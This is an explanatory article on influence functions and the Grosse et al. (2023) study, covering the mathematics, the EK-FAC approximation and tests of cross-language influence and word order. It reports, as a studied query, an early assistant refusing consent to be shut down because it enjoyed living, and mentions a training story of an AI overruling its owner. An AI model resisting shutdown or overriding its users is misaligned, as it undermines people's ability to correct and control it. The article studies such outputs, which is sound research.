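# Influence functions and transfer between languages: what Grosse et al. (2023) found as models grew

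## What does an influence score measure, and how is it computed for a large model?

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a model's parameters, and so its outputs, would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to check whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. It is now one of the main tools of training data attribution, a group of methods for estimating how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output. Researchers use attribution to debug models and choose training data. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on language models, adds crediting and compensating the data's rights holders to these uses.

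A language model learns from a large body of text, its pretraining data, by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. When a model writes something surprising, it is hard to tell which training texts led to it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how adding one more copy of a given text to the training data would affect a given output. They studied four models with roughly 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Earlier work had applied influence functions to networks with at most 300 million parameters.

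In an example used throughout the study, a user told an early Anthropic assistant that its experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, writing that it enjoyed living and learning. The model may have spliced together sentences from its training data, or it may have generalized from texts about survival that share no wording with the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary published with the paper, explains how influence might distinguish the two. If the model splices, the most influential texts should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. If they share only its theme, the model has probably learned something more abstract. The study's experiment with translated queries extends this reasoning, because an English passage can hardly influence a Korean answer by supplying its words.

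### From a reweighted training set to a score

Suppose the training data consist of $N$ examples, and a loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts example $z$. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now add an example $z_m$ with a weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

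Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original training problem, and setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds one copy of $z_m$. The best parameters change as $\epsilon$ increases, and the influence function is their rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$.

The slope follows from the fact that the gradient of the whole objective is zero at an optimum. Raising $\epsilon$ slightly adds a small multiple of $\nabla L(z_m)$ to this gradient, and the parameters move until the gradient is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The change in the gradient from moving the parameters must cancel the change from raising $\epsilon$, which gives $d\theta^*/d\epsilon = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$.

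A list of billions of parameter changes is of little use to anyone, so Grosse and colleagues convert it into a change in one quantity. They take a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion, and let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. The chain rule then yields

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$$

The term on the right is the training gradient, the direction in which the parameters must move to change the loss on the training sequence, here a 512-token piece of pretraining text. The term on the left is the query gradient. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, the minus sign turns this term into the gradient of the loss on the completion, and the score is positive when both texts push the parameters the same way. *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, from the documentation of the current software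 library Bergson, describes the calculation as roughly a similarity search over gradients, with a correction in the middle.

That correction, the inverse curvature matrix, gives more weight to agreement between gradients where the curvature is low. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the query and the training sequence both have the gradient (1, 1). If the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the parameters contribute 0.01 and 1 to the score. The first contributes less because changing it would make the model's predictions on the rest of the data much worse, so one extra example barely shifts it.

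### How large the scores are

An influence score estimates how much the log-probability of the whole completion would change if one more copy of the training sequence were added to the training data. A score of 1 means the completion's probability would be multiplied by $e$, about 2.72. A score of 0.1 means it would be multiplied by about 1.105, which would raise a probability of 1 percent to about 1.1 percent.

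Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 were rare, and that no sequence scored above 1 in the eight queries whose distributions they plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model. A typical completion carries far more than one unit of information on this logarithmic scale, so they concluded that the model had learned each answer from many texts. Those texts still contributed very unequally. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query.

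Raw scores should be compared between models with care. For the 810-million-parameter model, the paper prints a few scores above 1. The highest, 2.570, is for a text about the band Nickelback, and the query was a comic answer that mentions Nickelback. Read literally, this score means that one more copy of the text would make the answer about thirteen times as likely. The text printed for the largest model on the same query scores 0.096. In all seven queries for which the paper prints scores from both models, the smaller model's scores are higher. A lower absolute score in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the relationship between two texts has weakened, and it makes more sense to compare a score with others from the same model.

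### Networks without a unique optimum

The derivation above assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters. For a large neural network, this is false in two ways. First, many different settings of the parameters can fit the data equally well. The loss then has no curvature in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse. Second, developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting, so the gradient is not zero and the curvature in some directions can be negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

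Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the poor performance apart. They compared influence estimates with the result of actually retraining networks without one example, and split the mismatch into five sources. Most of it came from three: retraining from scratch can land in a different optimum, the usual fix for a non-invertible matrix ties the parameters to their present values, and retraining also continues an unfinished optimization. None of these is a mistake in the arithmetic. Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates were accurate answers to a different question, which they then wrote down as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

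$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(h(\theta,x_i),\, h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ is the model's parameters at the end of training, whether or not training had converged, and $h$ is its outputs. The middle term is the loss on the extra example, as before. The first term uses a Bregman divergence, $D$, to penalize any change in the outputs on the training data. For the loss that language models use, this is equivalent to retraining on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The last term penalizes any change in the parameters, with a strength $\lambda$ known as damping.

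With $\epsilon = 0$ both penalties vanish exactly at $\theta^s$, so the finished model is an optimum of this new problem by construction, and the slope argument goes through again. The result has the same shape as before, with one replacement:

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z_m,\theta^s)$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a curvature matrix that treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with its parameters. It has no negative curvature, so adding $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction guarantees that the resulting matrix has an inverse. An influence score therefore estimates how the finished model would change if one text were given slightly more weight while the model was otherwise held close to its current state. Grosse and colleagues explicitly left open whether real training would behave the same way.

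The PBRF is a good description of what influence estimates compute. Bae and colleagues tested five network designs on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and found Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between influence estimates and the PBRF. Rank correlations varied more, falling to 0.52 for one network.

### Approximating the curvature matrix

$G$ has a row and a column for every parameter. For 52 billion parameters that would be about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. Earlier work used LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that refines an estimate of the product $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ without building the matrix. It often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must start over for each new query. Grosse and colleagues instead used Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature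 (EK-FAC), an approximation to $G$ that is fitted once per model and takes little computation to invert.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. Grosse et al. scored only the MLP weights and treated everything else as fixed. They chose the MLP weights because these make up most of the parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them, though they concede that this choice probably misses some patterns of influence. They also ignored all interaction between different layers, which breaks $G$ into one block per weight matrix.

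Even one block is enormous. An MLP weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of $G$ has 16 trillion entries. What saves the calculation is the form of the gradient. For a single token, the gradient of each weight is the product of two numbers: the activation $a$ that comes in on the input side, and the gradient $g$ that comes back from the output side. Five thousand numbers therefore determine all 4 million. If activations and output-side gradients were statistically independent, the same economy would apply to the curvature:

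$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole matrix $S$ to form a larger matrix. The two factors have 1 million and 16 million entries, and the inverse of their Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of their inverses. To estimate the factors, the team ran text through the model, sampled the target tokens from the model's own output probabilities, and averaged over many batches.

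Independence is a strong assumption, so EK-FAC adds an eigenvalue correction. Any curvature matrix has principal directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives the curvature along it. EK-FAC keeps the directions from the Kronecker form but replaces its eigenvalues with the average squared size of the real gradients along each direction. The correction matters especially for transformers, because the gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. The curvature would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if they contributed independently, but with the square of that number if they all contributed the same thing. For 512 tokens the two cases differ by a factor of 512, and the truth presumably varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as though tokens were independent, then used the measured eigenvalues to correct for the difference.

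*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) later measured how much error each of these shortcuts adds, using networks small enough to do the full calculation. Leaving out the eigenvalue correction accounted for 35 to 70 percent of the total error in the curvature, depending on the network and the length of training. EK-FAC gave better influence scores than the uncorrected version but worse ones than an exact calculation for each layer, because it can rescale the principal directions but not rotate them. The networks classified tiny images of digits, so the percentages may not carry over to transformers.

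Once the eigenvalues are available, damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each. The study set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. Without damping, the formula would divide by numbers close to zero in nearly flat directions, and those directions would dominate the score.

The largest model needed a further approximation to save memory. In the example above, EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers for 4 million weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each and ignored the connections between the blocks. When they tried this on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores correlated slightly less well with those from full EK-FAC. The loss is small, but it affects only the largest of the four models in any comparison of sizes.

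### Searching the training data

With the approximation in place, computing the curvature-corrected query gradient takes only a few matrix multiplications. Most of the computation now goes into the remaining step, which is multiplying that result with the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Computing gradients for the entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, in the millions of dollars, and a naive approach would repeat that for every query.

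The team first tried filtering documents with TF-IDF, a classical search technique that ranks them by the tokens they share with a query and gives more weight to rare tokens. They computed influence only for the 10,000 best matches. Such a filter can miss influential documents that share few words with the query. In the largest model, for example, a passage about a man dying of thirst in the desert was among the most influential for the shutdown query, though it shares little vocabulary with a conversation about switching off an AI. The problem would be worse between languages. An English text and a Korean query share almost no tokens, so the filter would discard the text before anyone measured its influence, and the missing score would look like an absence of transfer. In a talk on the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said that the filter had added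 too much bias to be workable.

The filtered set helped Grosse et al. decide how much unfiltered text to search. They estimated how many random sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the top ten from the filtered set. About 5 million was enough for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million, or about 5 billion tokens. That is a fraction of the corpus, so the study's "top" sequences are the most influential ones in a large sample.

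Query batching made a scan of this size feasible. The gradient of a training sequence does not depend on the query, so one pass over the data can serve many queries, provided that all the query gradients fit in memory. Each query gradient has one number for every weight included in the analysis, so the team compressed them. For each weight matrix, they stored a rank-32 approximation of the gradient, which is a sum of 32 products of one column and one row. For a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, this takes 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Scores from the compressed gradients were almost identical to the originals, and Grosse said a batch usually had about 50 queries.

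Some high-scoring sequences got almost all of their score from a handful of tokens and often looked irrelevant to the query. Grosse et al. used a numerical rule to mark these sequences as spurious and, unless they said otherwise, showed the highest-scoring sequence that passed. They did not know whether the excluded cases were errors of the algorithm or genuine influence.

### The check against the PBRF

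Because the influence score relies on many approximations, Grosse and colleagues tested whether it still tracks what it is meant to estimate. They solved the PBRF problem directly, by training further under its penalties, and correlated the results with the influence scores. They used two regression datasets and three image datasets, with 500 random training examples each and ten repetitions with different test examples. They compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain dot product of the two gradients, which leaves out the curvature.

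EK-FAC and LiSSA both correlated better with the PBRF than the dot product did on every dataset. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and ran orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Grosse recalled in his talk that the team had at first regarded EK-FAC as a naive baseline, too quick to be accurate. The methods ranked the same way on the 810-million-parameter language model, where the team averaged over five queries. That evidence is somewhat weaker because the PBRF could only be approximated for a model of that size. The team ran many optimization steps but could not be sure they had reached the solution.

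EK-FAC also appeared to find more relevant sequences than the dot product in actual searches. Grosse et al. used both methods to rank 100,000 sequences on the 810-million-parameter model, for a query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index". Of the top 50 results, 36 contained a relevant keyword from the query with EK-FAC, compared with 10 with the dot product. For the shutdown query, the dot product ranked a transcript of a craft tutorial first.

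EK-FAC remains in use. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, computes its scores with the damped version and interprets them as approximations to the PBRF. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), including Bae and Grosse, point out that EK-FAC has a bias that more computing power does not reduce, whereas LiSSA converges on the right answer if it runs for long enough. They used EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA-style iterations and got more accurate scores after a few hundred steps.

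The check's main limitation for the 2023 results is that the only language model it tested was the smallest of the four, and none of its five queries was a translated one. The accuracy of the scores for the three larger models, where influence between languages appeared, is extrapolated from this check.

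## What did the experiment on translated queries do and find?

Grosse and colleagues tested influence between languages with two of their English queries. In "shutdown", the assistant declines to be switched off. In "water", the prompt "Water is composed of" is followed by the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". For each query, they found the ten English training sequences with the highest influence scores in each of the four models. They then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and measured the same ten sequences' influence on the translated completions.

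The experiment translated only the queries and kept the training sequences in English. Two queries, each translated into two languages and scored against ten sequences in four models, give 160 cross-language scores. The original English queries give another 80 scores for comparison.

In the 810-million-parameter model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew gradually with model size. The team published this result as a grid of shaded cells, with one column for each sequence and one row for each language. They gave no table of numbers, so readers can see the direction of the change but cannot measure it. Anthropic describes the influence as getting "considerably stronger" with size. The paper claims only a gradual increase, but Grosse went further in his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, dated December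 2023. He said that for the shutdown query in the largest model, influence between languages was "just as strong as the monolingual influence".

### From shared words to shared themes

The translated queries fit a wider pattern in the study, in which the most influential texts for small models tend to share strings of words with the query, while those for large models tend to share its subject. For the shutdown query, the smallest model's top ten include a news report about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing", a passage claiming that stock market colleges "want to continue existing", and a set of spam comments containing "as long as". The assistant's answer contains both "continue existing" and "as long as", but these texts are otherwise unrelated to it.

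The ten most influential training sequences for the largest model include a science fiction scene in which a crew says goodbye to HAL, a computer that seems lonely. Another is a list of stock replies for a chatbot to give when users ask about its feelings, and a third is a story about a household AI that overrules its owner for his own good.

A school arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends shows the same change. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues print part of a legal text about the clips that secure an elevator car, after skipping five higher-ranked texts that only repeated tokens such as "add". For the largest model, the top text is a transcript of someone working through a trigonometry problem.

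The change is incomplete, since at least three of the largest model's ten shutdown texts still share a distinctive phrase with the query. In one, aliens consider whether to let humanity "continue existing". An essay on bodily autonomy contains "do not consent", and a political commentary contains "on the continuation of". The first two are also close to the query in theme, so we cannot tell from the lists alone how much of their influence comes from the wording.

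*Under the Influence* reports a compatible trend in much smaller models. For sentences with reflexives, such as "himself", influence functions surfaced more related grammatical structures as the models grew. Each model was trained only once, although influence scores can vary between training runs.

### Why influence between languages needs shared representations

The form of the gradient explains why a high score between languages is informative. Take one token from the query and one from the training sequence. Each token's gradient is the product of its activation $a$ and its output-side gradient $g$, so if curvature is ignored, the pair contributes

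$$\langle g_q a_q^\top,\; g_t a_t^\top \rangle = (a_q^\top a_t)\,(g_q^\top g_t)$$

The first factor measures whether the layer is in a similar state after reading the two texts. The second measures whether the same change in the layer's output would make both continuations more likely. The two are multiplied, so a pair of tokens contributes nothing if either factor is zero. The full score adds these products over all pairs of tokens and all MLP layers. The Kronecker approximation to the curvature keeps the same form and reweights each factor, but with damping and the eigenvalue correction, the score no longer splits exactly into two factors.

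An English sentence and its Korean translation share almost no tokens, so they enter the network as different vectors. Their activations can become similar only if the layers turn both into a similar internal state. The gradients at the output also start out different, because the model has to predict different tokens in each language. A substantial influence score between languages therefore implies that the model uses some of the same internal representations for both. Those representations don't have to capture the full meaning, since a shared topic, tone or dialogue format could also produce some overlap.

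The following invented example shows the effect of sharing for one token in each text, without curvature. The training text is in English.

| Query | Activation similarity | Output-gradient similarity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English, in either model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Korean, in a small model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Korean, in a large model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The Korean score rises from about 1 percent of the English score to about 42 percent. Because the score is the product of the two similarities, it can be low even when the languages partly share representations. Two similarities of 0.3, for example, would give a score of only 0.09. A small model with a near-zero score may therefore still have some overlap between its representations of the two languages.

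This reasoning suggests that influence between languages should be strongest in the middle layers of the network, away from the input and output tokens. Grosse and colleagues have related evidence from English queries. Each influence score is a sum of contributions from individual layers. They averaged these contributions over the top 500 sequences for each of 50 queries and found that influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top.

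The most influential texts differed between layers. For two queries, the team recomputed the influence scores using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. The middle third gave the most abstract matches. For the inflation query, the top texts for the lower and upper thirds both named the Consumer Price Index. The top text for the middle third discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and housing prices without naming the index. For a separate query that asks for a translation from English into Mandarin, most of the influence came from the middle layers.

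The team did not publish a breakdown by layer for the Korean and Turkish queries. Influence on the English water query was concentrated in the upper layers, where matches tend to stay close to the wording. The influence on its translations might come from the middle layers instead, or the upper layers might share more between languages than the English examples suggest.

### Did the small model lose the language or the matching words?

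The shutdown result is hard to interpret because the experiment used a different set of ten sequences for each model. Many of the smallest model's sequences ranked highly because they contained phrases such as "continue existing". One of them, an article about an Israeli coalition, has little else in common with an answer about being switched off. Translating the query into Korean removes those phrases, so the scores could collapse even if the model represented survival in the same way in both languages.

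In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and Paulo (2026) describe a related weakness of the method. They argue that attributing behavior through single test examples can favor similar syntax over similar meaning. The shutdown query is one such test example.

An English paraphrase of the queries would have helped separate the two explanations. If the small model's scores also fell to almost nothing on the paraphrase, the loss of matching words would be enough to explain the result. If they fell that far only in Korean, the change of language would be the more likely cause. The team reported no such control for these queries, and they did not score the same English texts on all four models.

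The selection also favors the English row of the grid. The ten sequences were chosen from the millions scanned because they scored high on the English query, and estimation error probably inflated some of those scores. The sequences were not chosen for their scores on the translated queries, so those scores would tend to be lower even if language made no difference.

The water query is a better test because, for simple factual queries, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 100 sequences often contained the information needed to complete the sentence, whatever the size of the model. The largest model's top text for "water" is a passage about hydrogen cars that contains the query's sentence word for word. Translating the query removes the matching words for every model, but a text that states the fact remains relevant to the Korean and Turkish versions. Even so, the smallest model showed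 almost no influence between languages on this query, and that influence again grew with model size. Irrelevant training texts are therefore a much less convincing explanation for this pattern.

Two omissions weaken the water test. The team did not print the smallest model's ten sequences for this query, so their relevance is only inferred from the general pattern. They also did not print the translations of "water", though they printed those of "shutdown". Korean and Turkish normally put the verb at the end, after "hydrogen and oxygen", so a translator would have to reword the sentence to divide it where the English prompt ends. How the translator reworded it could affect the scores, because the study's English-Mandarin test shows that influence depends strongly on word order.

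### Are the shades comparable between models?

Raw scores often fall as models grow, as in the Nickelback example. For "trade", a query in which the assistant rejects a bargain between helpfulness and harmlessness, the English text printed for the smallest model scores 0.681 and the text printed for the largest scores 0.126. The fall is not always steady. For a query about who brought the Ring to Mount Doom, the top score is 0.409 in the smallest model, 0.715 in the 6.4-billion-parameter model and 0.119 in the largest.

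This matters for the grid because Grosse and colleagues do not say whether all the models share one color scale. Suppose a Korean version of "trade" scored 0.06 in both the smallest and the largest model. That would be about 9 percent of the English score in the smallest model and 48 percent in the largest. The Korean cells would be much darker in the largest model if each model had its own scale, but would look the same in both if the scale were shared.

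Whether the scales are separate or common, darker Korean cells mean that Korean scores rose relative to English ones, as long as the top English scores for "shutdown" and "water" also fall with size. If the scale is common, the Korean scores also rose in absolute terms. The grid is therefore evidence that large models treat the two versions of a query more alike, and weaker evidence that one English text influences a Korean answer more in a large model. Grosse et al. also compare Korean scores with English ones in their remark about the largest model, but they give no numbers, so nobody can check how close to equal the scores were.

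### Missing comparisons

The team did not test the reverse direction, which would mean scoring influential Korean or Turkish texts on English queries. According to crowdworkers' summaries, three of the six top sequences listed for the 6.4-billion-parameter model on the English inflation query contain German or Italian passages about inflation. This is weak evidence of transfer to English, because the documents mix several languages and topics, and the German word for inflation is also "Inflation".

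*How do languages influence each other?* (2023) measured influence in both directions between languages, which the experiment on translated queries did not. It studied models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, and averaged the influence of 2,000 training examples in each language on test examples in every language. On XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average was 0.603 from English to Spanish and 0.633 from Spanish to English. The average from Spanish to Spanish was 0.597, slightly below the average from English to Spanish. These scores are not on the same scale as those from the 2023 pretraining experiment, but they show that testing every pair of languages is useful because each score between languages can then be compared with others.

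Grosse and colleagues had no equivalent comparison within Korean or Turkish, and they did not report which training texts most influenced the translated queries overall. Korean texts might have scored far higher than the ten English ones, or only slightly higher. The experiment can therefore show that English text influences a Korean answer, but not how much of the answer depends on it.

Grosse et al. also did not report scores for randomly chosen English texts. If larger models gave higher scores to almost any English text on a Korean query, the darker cells would be weak evidence about the ten selected sequences. A separate test makes this less likely. They wrote artificial training sequences about a fictional president and a fictional substance, and irrelevant sequences had almost no influence on queries about those subjects. But that test was in English, so it cannot rule out a general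 effect between languages.

The paper also does not state how much Korean or Turkish text the models had seen, or how well each model could read and write those languages. A model that can barely produce a Korean sentence may need to learn spelling and grammar before any knowledge from English can help. Its near-zero scores would then reflect poor Korean, and the scores could increase with model size partly because larger models are more competent in the language. The shutdown answer came from a larger English-speaking assistant, not from any of the four models, and the scores concern how likely each model would be to produce a human translation of it.

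The translations differ from the original in small ways. Both shutdown prompts keep the English labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", which could link them to English dialogues. The labels cannot explain the whole result, since the smallest model was given them too and the English water query has no labels. The Turkish completion also repeats, in slightly different words, its sentence about enjoying living and learning. A model can partly copy the second version from the first, and the score covers both. The Korean completion keeps the part about enjoying living but leaves out learning. These differences are unlikely to create a trend across four models, but they make it risky to compare the Korean and Turkish rows with each other.

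## How far can the method be trusted?

An influence score may not describe a deployed AI system accurately, for three reasons. First, the calculation may misestimate the PBRF, the change that one extra text would cause in a finished model held close to its present state. Second, the PBRF may differ from the change that real training would cause. Third, the pretrained models that Grosse and colleagues studied differ from the assistants people use.

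### Does the score match the PBRF?

Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP weights, so they missed any influence that passes through changes to the attention layers or to the embeddings, which represent tokens as they enter the network. The missing input embeddings probably matter little between languages. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, note that two texts share an embedding parameter only where they contain the same token, and an English text shares almost no tokens with a Korean query. Omitting the attention layers is more serious, and the 2023 study gives no estimate of how much influence they would add.

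The finding that middle layers give the most abstract matches depends on treating the layers as independent. Without that assumption, an influence score doesn't split cleanly into one contribution per layer.

The team checked its scores against the PBRF in only one language model, the smallest, and "water" was not among the five queries. The 52-billion-parameter model also needed an extra approximation that split its matrices into blocks. The team tested this step on the smallest model, using a different set of five queries that included "water" and "shutdown", and found that it slightly reduced accuracy. The loss could be larger at 52 billion parameters, but it is unlikely to explain the whole language result, because the reported increase was gradual and the two middle models did not use the extra step.

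Damping makes models of different sizes harder to compare, because its strength is part of the definition of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and differs between models. Even perfectly accurate scores from two models would therefore measure slightly different quantities.

A better approximation of the curvature does not always find better texts. Hong and colleagues had found that much of the error in the curvature matrix comes from leaving out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. *Under the Influence* tested attribution with and without the correction, found no clear improvement from it, and used the simpler version, K-FAC, in its main tests.

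### Does the PBRF match real training?

Influence scores cannot represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. Grosse and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention mechanisms that copy patterns from earlier in a text. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, cites evidence that induction heads form abruptly and early. A text that helped form an induction head might get a low score at the end of training, when the head is already in place.

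The same could be true of representations that two languages share. Suppose a model learned from bilingual web pages, early in training, to treat the English and Korean words for water alike. An English chemistry text could then influence the Korean "water" query and get a high score. The bilingual pages might score low, even though the English text would have had no effect without them. The 2023 scores are evidence that a finished model shares something between languages, but we can't use them to identify which texts caused the sharing.

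Biderman and colleagues point out that texts have more influence on a model if they appear late in training. They also distinguish a text's average contribution across training runs on reshuffled data from its contribution to one particular model, given the order in which that model was trained on the data. Researchers often confuse the two. The PBRF starts from one particular model, but it doesn't account for when that model was trained on each text.

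Retraining also involves chance. If researchers remove one text and retrain with a different random seed, the new seed may affect the result more than the missing text does. *Under the Influence* cites work showing that the effect of leaving out a single example is highly sensitive to this randomness. Grosse and colleagues had one model of each size, so some of the difference between any two sizes could be due to chance. A gradual rise across all four sizes, for both queries, would be less likely to happen by chance.

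### Do the results apply to assistants?

Grosse et al. (2023) analyzed pretrained models, but many of their queries, including "shutdown", came from conversations with a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They therefore interpreted the scores narrowly, as showing which texts helped make the model able to give an answer before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant chose that answer over another. They were also unsure how far their conclusions would apply to a model as large as the assistant.

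The method is difficult to extend to fine-tuning. Many parameter settings would fit the small fine-tuning dataset equally well, and which one the model ends up with depends on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining. Current influence functions do not model this dependence.

This gap matters more for the "shutdown" query than for "water". "Water" is a plain sentence that any pretrained model might complete, so its scores concern the behavior the team wanted to explain. "Shutdown" is about how an assistant responds to a threat to its existence, which developers may deliberately change in fine-tuning. A strong influence from English science fiction on the Korean version in a pretrained model might not remain after fine-tuning.

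### Word order: a limit of the model or of the method?

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the most influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. To investigate, they invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and wrote training sequences that stated it in various ways. They then measured each sequence's influence on a query with the office in the prompt and the name as the completion.

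Rewording the fact made little difference to the score as long as the name came after the office. When the name came first, the score dropped. Deleting the office from the reversed sentence did not lower it further, so the remaining score came from the name alone. The model had apparently learned nothing from the reversed sentence about who held the office.

Translation showed a similar pattern. One query is an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, a text alternating English sentences with their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. The same text with each pair reversed scored 0.030, and the Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020. Reversing the pairs therefore cut the total by a factor of only about four, whereas Grosse and colleagues describe the usual drop as at least tenfold. However, most of the remaining score seems to come from the Mandarin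 itself. Subtracting 0.020 from both totals leaves 0.096 for the English in the original order and 0.010 in the reversed order, a nearly tenfold drop.

The team's explanation is that a transformer processes the words it has already read from the bottom layers upward, but works out the details of the next word in its top layers. In the Astrobia query, the lower layers must represent the office and the upper layers produce the name, but the reversed sentence trains the lower layers on the name and the upper layers on the office. Layers do not share weights, so learning the fact in one order does not directly update the weights needed for the other order.

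The formula for the score leads to the same prediction, because a pair of tokens contributes little unless both their activations and their output-side gradients are similar. In the query, the model must predict "Zorald Pfaff" after text about the Astrobian presidency. No point in the reversed sentence is similar to this in both activations and gradients.

A low score could mean that models cannot learn a fact backwards, or that they learn it over many training steps that reorganize several layers. Influence functions would miss the second case because they measure the effect of small changes around the final weights. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that their experiments concern influence functions and not the full training procedure.

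Training experiments soon favored the first explanation. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. The failure persisted across model sizes and families. Models could make the inference when the statement was in their prompt, so the problem was in how they learned from training text. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 percent of the time, but only 33 percent when given the parent and asked for the child.

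Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the reversal curse by also training models on reversed text that kept names and other chosen phrases intact. Their result suggests that models need to see a fact in both orders, as the influence scores implied.

For facts, influence functions seem to have detected a real weakness in the models. It is less clear whether they did so for translation, because translation is a general skill that a model picks up from many texts. Neither study trained a model on text where the Mandarin comes before the English and then tested how well it translated English into Mandarin.

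The near-zero scores between languages in the smallest model are just as ambiguous. English text may not improve that model's Korean at all, or it may help through changes that the method cannot detect. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the model to find out which is true.

### What happens when researchers retrain the model?

Two teams recently tested influence functions by retraining small models. In *Under the Influence*, published in November 2026, one team chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on all the data and another on what was left, then kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern or fact. They compared three versions of influence functions on GPT-2-type models trained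 on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten had the target pattern. The highest share was 51 percent for questions such as "Which girls ran?" and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30 percent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the highest share was 35 percent for a model trained on a general collection of texts and 26 percent for one trained on Wikipedia.

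A miss in this test is not always a mistake, because many of the other sentences for the grammatical patterns were related to the target, as "the boy hurt his knee" is related to "the boy hurt himself". The models could also often get facts from other texts, since removing the relevant sentences cut accuracy by less than four percentage points. For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19 percent mentioned both halves.

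More worryingly, influence functions can miss training text that a simple keyword search would find. A standard search algorithm found reflexive sentences 100 percent of the time and equaled the best influence function on the "Which girls ran?" pattern, though it did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

These figures also depend on subtracting each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one, which Grosse et al. (2023) did not do. Without this subtraction, the top-ranked sentences for reflexives and for words like "anymore" did not reliably show the target pattern. The 2023 study scored one completion at a time, so the texts that ranked highest for its "shutdown" query may reflect the answer's tone or format as much as its refusal.

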